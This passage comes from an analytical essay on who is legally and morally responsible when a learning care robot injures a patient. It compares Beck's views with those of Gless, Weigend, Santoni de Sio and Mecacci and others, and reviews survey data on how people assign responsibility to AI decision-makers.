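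Danaher also sets a high bar for deserving punishment, since he excludes ordinary negligence. German criminal law punishes negligent injury, so a court could convict some people who, in his view, don't deserve punishment. The legal gap may therefore be smaller than the one he describes, although a small fine for a programmer's slight carelessness might not satisfy anyone.

He thinks that if he is right about the desire, people may look for scapegoats and lose trust in the law. He also thinks opponents of retribution could use such cases to argue for a system that focuses on reducing harm. Beck shares the worry about scapegoats. They differ over how much a public decision can achieve, because people may still want revenge when a risk their society voted to accept causes harm. Interviews with victims who had knowingly accepted the risk would be better evidence on this than experiments with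 strangers.

In 2020, Beck was less willing to give up punishment across the whole field. She wrote that compensation and better regulation alone might not restore trust in the law after a serious injury, and that money might not fully make up for the wrong to the victim. A criminal conviction also shows that a rule matters, more forcefully than other branches of law can. This need not contradict what she told Horizons, since people can accept that one accident ends without a conviction and still object if no robot accident ever leads to one. She considered whether the law might punish people for creating dangerous situations, or look at who holds power over the technology. But she left such a change to the legislature and was unsure it was possible.

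### How far the law may excuse makers

Gless and colleagues start from a stricter position. A zoo manager who releases a tiger that kills people cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are unpredictable, because their unpredictability is why he had to keep the cage shut. In the same way, a learning robot's unpredictability gives its producer, programmer and owner a duty of care. General foresight, which Beck hesitates to rely on, can therefore be enough for a charge of negligence.

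They then relax the duty because robots are useful. Makers would fulfil it by using the best available knowledge to design, test and monitor their robots. They would have to watch closely how the robots learn, react at once to reports of harm, and take a robot off the market if they could neither explain nor correct its failures. If three other nursing homes had reported early releases and the care robot's maker had ignored the reports, the people responsible could be guilty of negligent injury. If the maker had met all these requirements and had no warning, the law would attribute the fall to "society", which had accepted the remaining risk. Toys and other robots of less social value would have to meet stricter standards.

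The main disagreement with Beck is over a question she raised in 2020, whether the robot's part in the decision might already break the link between the maker and the harm. Gless and colleagues oppose a general exemption for makers on this ground, for two reasons. First, a car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement may seem to have acted on its own when the real cause was bad programming. Second, since nobody can punish the robot, breaking the link would leave no one to hold responsible, and robots might lose public support. The first reason is better, because the second comes close to treating someone as guilty merely because a culprit is needed.

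Gless and colleagues also describe how makers could escape blame without any public decision. If someone persuades another person to walk in the forest and a falling tree kills that person, criminal law treats the death as a normal risk of life. In 2016 they thought that robots were not yet such a risk, but that self-driving cars might become one. Manufacturers would then be protected from punishment only because people had got used to their products. Beck's demand for a deliberate choice is a good objection to this. Gless and colleagues still end close to her position, concluding that each society must decide for itself which risks to exempt from criminal responsibility. For care robots, that decision should depend on whether patients fall less often with them than with nurses, and on whether monitoring can detect a dangerous change in time.

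### Punishing the company

One of the three, Thomas Weigend, later proposed extending companies' criminal responsibility to harm done by their robots (*Forms of Robot Liability*, 2024). A company would be responsible only if it controlled the robot, benefited from its work, and was itself at fault, for example because it had trained the robot badly or let it teach itself without supervision. A prosecutor would have to show that the company could have avoided the harm with proper care, but would not have to identify the employee who made the mistake.

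If the care robot's maker had never assigned anyone to check how the release times were changing, a court could convict the company without naming an engineer. If the company had monitored the robots properly and still missed the change, it would go unpunished. Weigend rejects automatic punishment for every accident because it would discourage companies from making useful robots. He mentions an alternative close to Beck's view, in which society accepts some of the risk and insurance compensates victims.

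Switzerland already has a similar law. Its courts can fine a company up to five million francs if the company's poor organisation makes it impossible to trace an offence to an individual. Germany has only administrative fines for companies, and a bill with stricter penalties failed in 2021.

Beck's 2020 article allows for collective responsibility in public law, which can set conditions for using robots, and in private law, which can compensate victims. But she thinks a criminal law that gives up individual responsibility would be hard to reconcile with the German legal system. Danaher's reason for doubt is that many people wanted individual bankers punished after the 2008 financial crisis, and fines for the banks did not satisfy them. Weigend himself reports the objection that a fine falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong.

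His main reason for the proposal is that the threat of punishment would make companies supervise their robots better, but he gives no measurements of this effect. Comparing companies that face criminal fines with similar ones that face only claims for damages would help to test it. The proposal also leaves part of Beck's problem unsolved. If the robot's designer, its manufacturer, the software supplier and the nursing home are separate companies, a legislature still has to decide which of them should answer for the fall.

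## The article in the debate over responsibility gaps

Beck's article is part of a debate among lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists about whether learning machines leave a gap in responsibility. They do not always read one another's work.

### Who cites the article

In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021), a legal scholar at Maastricht University, writes that autonomous machines lead to an "accountability gap", meaning that nobody is responsible under current law for some harm that the victim should not have to bear. She cites Beck's article and the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner for this, and again for a similar gap in tort law, the law on compensation for wrongs such as careless injury. Her own example is a software agent that breaks a contract in Germany. The program cannot owe anything, and its operator escapes liability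 by showing that he violated no duty himself, so the other party bears the loss.

Beck was more cautious, arguing only that existing rules may leave a victim unable to show who is responsible. Waltermann also reaches a different conclusion. She argues that because law is a human construction, a legislature can hold a machine responsible even if it lacks consciousness or free will, and can hold the people behind it responsible too. Beck's argument leaves legislatures free to do this, but she warns about how it could affect ideas of personhood and dignity.

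Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) take up this warning in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*. They cite Beck and two other works for the extension of Matthias's gap to more specific kinds of responsibility, and Beck alone for the point that holding machines responsible could have repercussions for moral and legal institutions. The second citation is closer to what is distinctive in Beck's article. A paper in a Hungarian journal, *The source of unexplored opportunities or an unpredictable risk factor?*, also lists Beck's article in its references.

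Criminal lawyers often cite Beck's other papers. Gless and colleagues cite her 2014 chapter on the diffusion of legal responsibility. Simmler and Markwalder cite her 2016 article in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, which has negligence and electronic personhood in its title. This is probably because the *AI & Society* article is largely about who pays damages.

Some philosophers write about the responsibility gap without mentioning Beck. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) does not cite her article and relies on Ryan Calo and Ugo Pagallo for the legal side. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) reviews some twenty years of replies to Matthias and does not cite her either.

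### Answers to Matthias

Some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by a gap. In *Mind the gaps*, Burton, Habli, Lawton and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds. In a semantic gap, engineers cannot fully specify what a system should do. In a responsibility gap, the usual conditions for holding a person morally responsible are not met. In a liability gap, the usual conditions for compensating the victim are not met. All three could occur in the nursing home. Nobody could specify in advance how long the robot should hold each resident, it may be that nobody is to blame for the fall, and the patient may not be compensated. Beck's article is mainly about the liability gap, while most philosophers in this debate write about blame.

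Pessimists about blame think the gap is real and that nobody can close it. They argue that a machine cannot deserve punishment, and that the people around it neither controlled nor foresaw what it did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow concluded that it is unethical to use autonomous weapons in war unless someone can be held responsible for the weapons' decisions. A pessimist who applied this condition to nursing homes would exclude robots that learn.

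Others want to close the gap by giving someone the duty to answer for the machine. One proposal is for a person in high office to accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, as the director of the nursing home might for every future fall. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call this scapegoating. They also reject the idea that people are responsible because they knew something might go wrong. They point out that a tourist knows planes crash but is not responsible for his own death if his plane crashes. However, the tourist risks his own life, whereas the nursing home put somebody else at risk, which weakens the example.

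Their own solution starts from rights. People may act freely in a society only if they recognise the same freedom in others and can answer for violating it. A machine can do neither, so it has no freedom of its own and acts on the freedom its user lends it. The user therefore answers for the harm, unless the manufacturer was negligent. They compare the user to someone who helps an old man load a sofa into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The helper is responsible in a restricted sense, not as if he had committed the theft.

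On this view, the nursing home would answer for the patient's fall even if it had done everything right. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke expect such a rule to make users more careful and reward manufacturers of safer machines. That depends on users being able to tell which machines are safer, and a nursing home can hardly test how a robot's timing will change over eight months. The sofa example also doesn't fully support the rule, because the helper plausibly owes the owner an explanation, but it is much less clear that he should pay for the sofa.

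*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, denies that autonomous machines necessarily create a responsibility gap. It gives three conditions for moral responsibility: a causal role in the outcome, the ability to weigh reasons and decide, and the relevant knowledge. Matthias and Sparrow also require control over what happens next. The chapter rejects this condition with the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows she could have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one. She cannot control the steering wheel at that moment, but she is responsible because she knowingly took the risk. Likewise, the occupant of a self-driving car or the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for accidents of a foreseeable kind.

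The example shows that losing control at the last moment is not an excuse by itself. But the driver had control earlier, when she could have stayed at home, and how much we blame her for driving depends on how likely a seizure was. If she had gone years without one and her doctor had told her she could drive, many people would call the collision an accident. The nursing home is closer to a driver whose doctor had cleared her, since its robot had passed every test. The chapter concedes that a gap remains where nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

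Finally, some philosophers accept that there are gaps and are not troubled by them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare machines with bridges, which sometimes collapse despite reasonable precautions by everyone involved. If a technology lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible, they think society can accept that nobody is to blame for the remaining accidents. The handbook chapter adds that people can achieve what they want from blame in other ways. A programmer can correct the software to prevent a repetition, and a funeral can affirm a dead person's worth without a culprit. Both points apply to the patient's fall, where a fixed limit on the release time would protect the next resident better than a conviction.

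Beck takes different sides in the debate on damages and on punishment. She wants society to close the gap in responsibility for damages by deciding who is liable. On punishment, she is close to Simpson and Müller because she is willing to accept an accident without a conviction, although she was more hesitant in 2020.

Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace the debate back to an older question in the theory of responsibility, which is whether people are held responsible because they are responsible, or whether the practice of holding them responsible makes them so. Beck's word "ascribing" fits the second view, which is plausible for damages, but the German rule against punishment without guilt fits the first.

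### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think most of these answers fail because they treat several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, and the nursing home example can illustrate each of them.

| Gap | What is missing | In the nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame, given what she intended, knew or controlled | Nobody could predict or prevent the early release |
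| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The nurse cannot tell the patient's daughter why the robot let go |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain and justify their conduct to citizens | A public authority that bought the robots knows only what the manufacturer tells it |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm | The engineers look only at how fast transfers are |

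The four gaps have different causes. Learning makes a machine harder to predict, and even their designers cannot explain some systems. But companies also keep their software secret, governments hand decisions to private contractors, and engineers may sincerely believe that a product's effects on other people are not their concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore hold that systems that do not learn can produce gaps too, and that large bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before AI. Beck regards learning as the crucial difference, and she has the better argument about the patient's fall, which happened because the timing changed. On the daughter's unanswered question, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have the better argument, since a robot with secret software that no longer learned would leave the nurse just as helpless.

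They also criticise Simpson and Müller for letting technical feasibility determine the acceptable failure rate, because engineers would then in effect decide it. Engineers may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect, while an informed outsider disagrees. English courts faced this problem in medicine and stopped relying only on doctors' opinions about whether another doctor had been careless. Beck's call for a public decision about risk avoids this criticism, as long as the public does more than approve or reject a number that manufacturers propose.

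### The objection to purely legal solutions

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the belief that new liability rules, such as no-fault compensation or the electronic person, are enough to solve the problem. They do not oppose compensation, but they think deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident.

They give several reasons. Liability usually begins with provable harm, so a manufacturer that takes a reckless risk but happens to cause no harm pays nothing. A rich company may find it cheaper to pay damages than to change its product, and public criticism may then have more effect. Fault-based rules also work badly when many people each contribute a little to the harm, as with pollution, where it makes little sense to sue each person for a tiny share.

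The first reason is strong in the nursing home case. If the robot had let go too early 500 times without any resident falling, nobody would have had a claim, even though someone could have prevented the broken hip during those weeks. The second reason depends on the amounts, because a single claim for 50,000 euros may not trouble a large manufacturer but hundreds would.

Their alternative is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the whole system of machines, people and organisations has to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, including a resident's wish not to fall. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can and cannot do, be aware of her role and be able to fulfil it. For the care robot, this person could be an engineer who checks the release times every week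 and has the authority to stop the software from changing them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the idea to a 2018 collision in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, who was supposed to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also question Uber, which was testing unfinished features on public roads, and the state authorities, which had allowed this in order to attract technology companies. Beck similarly worries about making the human in the loop a scapegoat.

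Much of the objection does not apply to Beck's article. Her warning about personhood and dignity shows that she does not treat liability as a technical fix. She repeated the warning in *Legal Responsibility in the Case of Robotics* (2018), her short version of the article. She also asks first whether society wants the robots at all. A public debate on that question would require authorities and companies to give reasons, which is part of public accountability.

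Beck's proposal is weaker on active responsibility. If admissible risk protects everyone who keeps to the agreed conditions, an engineer who notices a danger outside those conditions has little legal reason to report it. Legislators could reduce this problem by making monitoring and reporting part of the conditions, but no rule will list every danger in advance, and reporting the others depends on engineers who care about the residents. On the other hand, even a well-supervised robot will occasionally drop someone, and meaningful human control, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer as a sketch for later work to develop, would not settle who pays the patient's hospital bill.

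### What people expect of machines

Knowing what people already think helps society choose who answers for a machine. Lima and colleagues ran two experiments, with about 200 people each, on bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant may go free before trial. They took 100 real cases from Broward County, Florida, where judges had used COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In the first experiment, either a program or a human adviser made a recommendation, which the judge always followed. In the second, a fictional scenario, either the program or a human judge made the decision.

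Each participant read eight short cases, four with a human and four with an AI program. The cases covered every combination of whether bail was granted and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Participants then rated statements about the adviser or decision-maker on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement (−3) to strong agreement (3). The statements covered eight notions of responsibility, with blame and praise counted as one. For half the participants, the statements concerned preventing new offences, and for the other half, protecting the defendant's rights.

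The table shows how much higher the ratings were for humans than for AI. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Notion | Meaning | Advisers | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Is in charge of the matter | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Power | Has the necessary skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Task | Has the job of doing it | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Obligation | Should make sure it happens | 0.28 | 0.21 |
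| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | (−0.02) |
| Cause | Brought the result about | (0.12) | (0.09) |
| Blame | Deserves blame for a bad result | (0.11) | (0.03) |
| Praise | Deserves praise for a good result | (0.13) | 0.46 |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | (0.12) | (−0.05) |

People therefore gave humans more of the forward-looking duties, along with the authority and skill to carry them out, but assigned blame and liability about equally to humans and machines. Blame and liability received the lowest ratings for both. Blame depended far more on the decision than on who made it, and was about one point higher when the defendant got bail. Answerability received the highest rating, as participants wanted a justification and expected it from an AI judge as much as from a human one.

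Lima and colleagues suggest that AI systems could be held responsible alongside their designers and users, which would match public opinion. The low ratings for blame and liability give this suggestion only weak support. Participants also could not say that the court, the government or the software company should pay. Lima and colleagues suspect that some had such bodies in mind, or expected no compensation, since at least 21 American states pay nothing to people who were wrongly imprisoned. Participants might answer differently about a patient with a broken hip. They were also younger, better educated and much more liberal than Americans in general. Some of the results conflict with earlier studies of self-driving cars and medical systems.

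Even a perfect survey of public expectations could not settle what the law should be. If the public wanted a program to pay compensation, a legislature would still have to decide whose money to use, because a program has no assets. Widespread anger at a nurse would not make her guilty of a fall she could not have prevented. Public expectations are better evidence of what people will miss if the law does not provide it. Here, they would miss an explanation, which a court can order a company to help provide even when nobody is to blame.

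A more useful study for Beck's purposes would ask nursing home residents and their families whether the manufacturer, the home, an insurer or a public fund should pay when a robot drops someone. It would ask them again after they had heard what each option costs and discussed it. If many changed their minds, legislators would have a reason to prefer the second set of answers.
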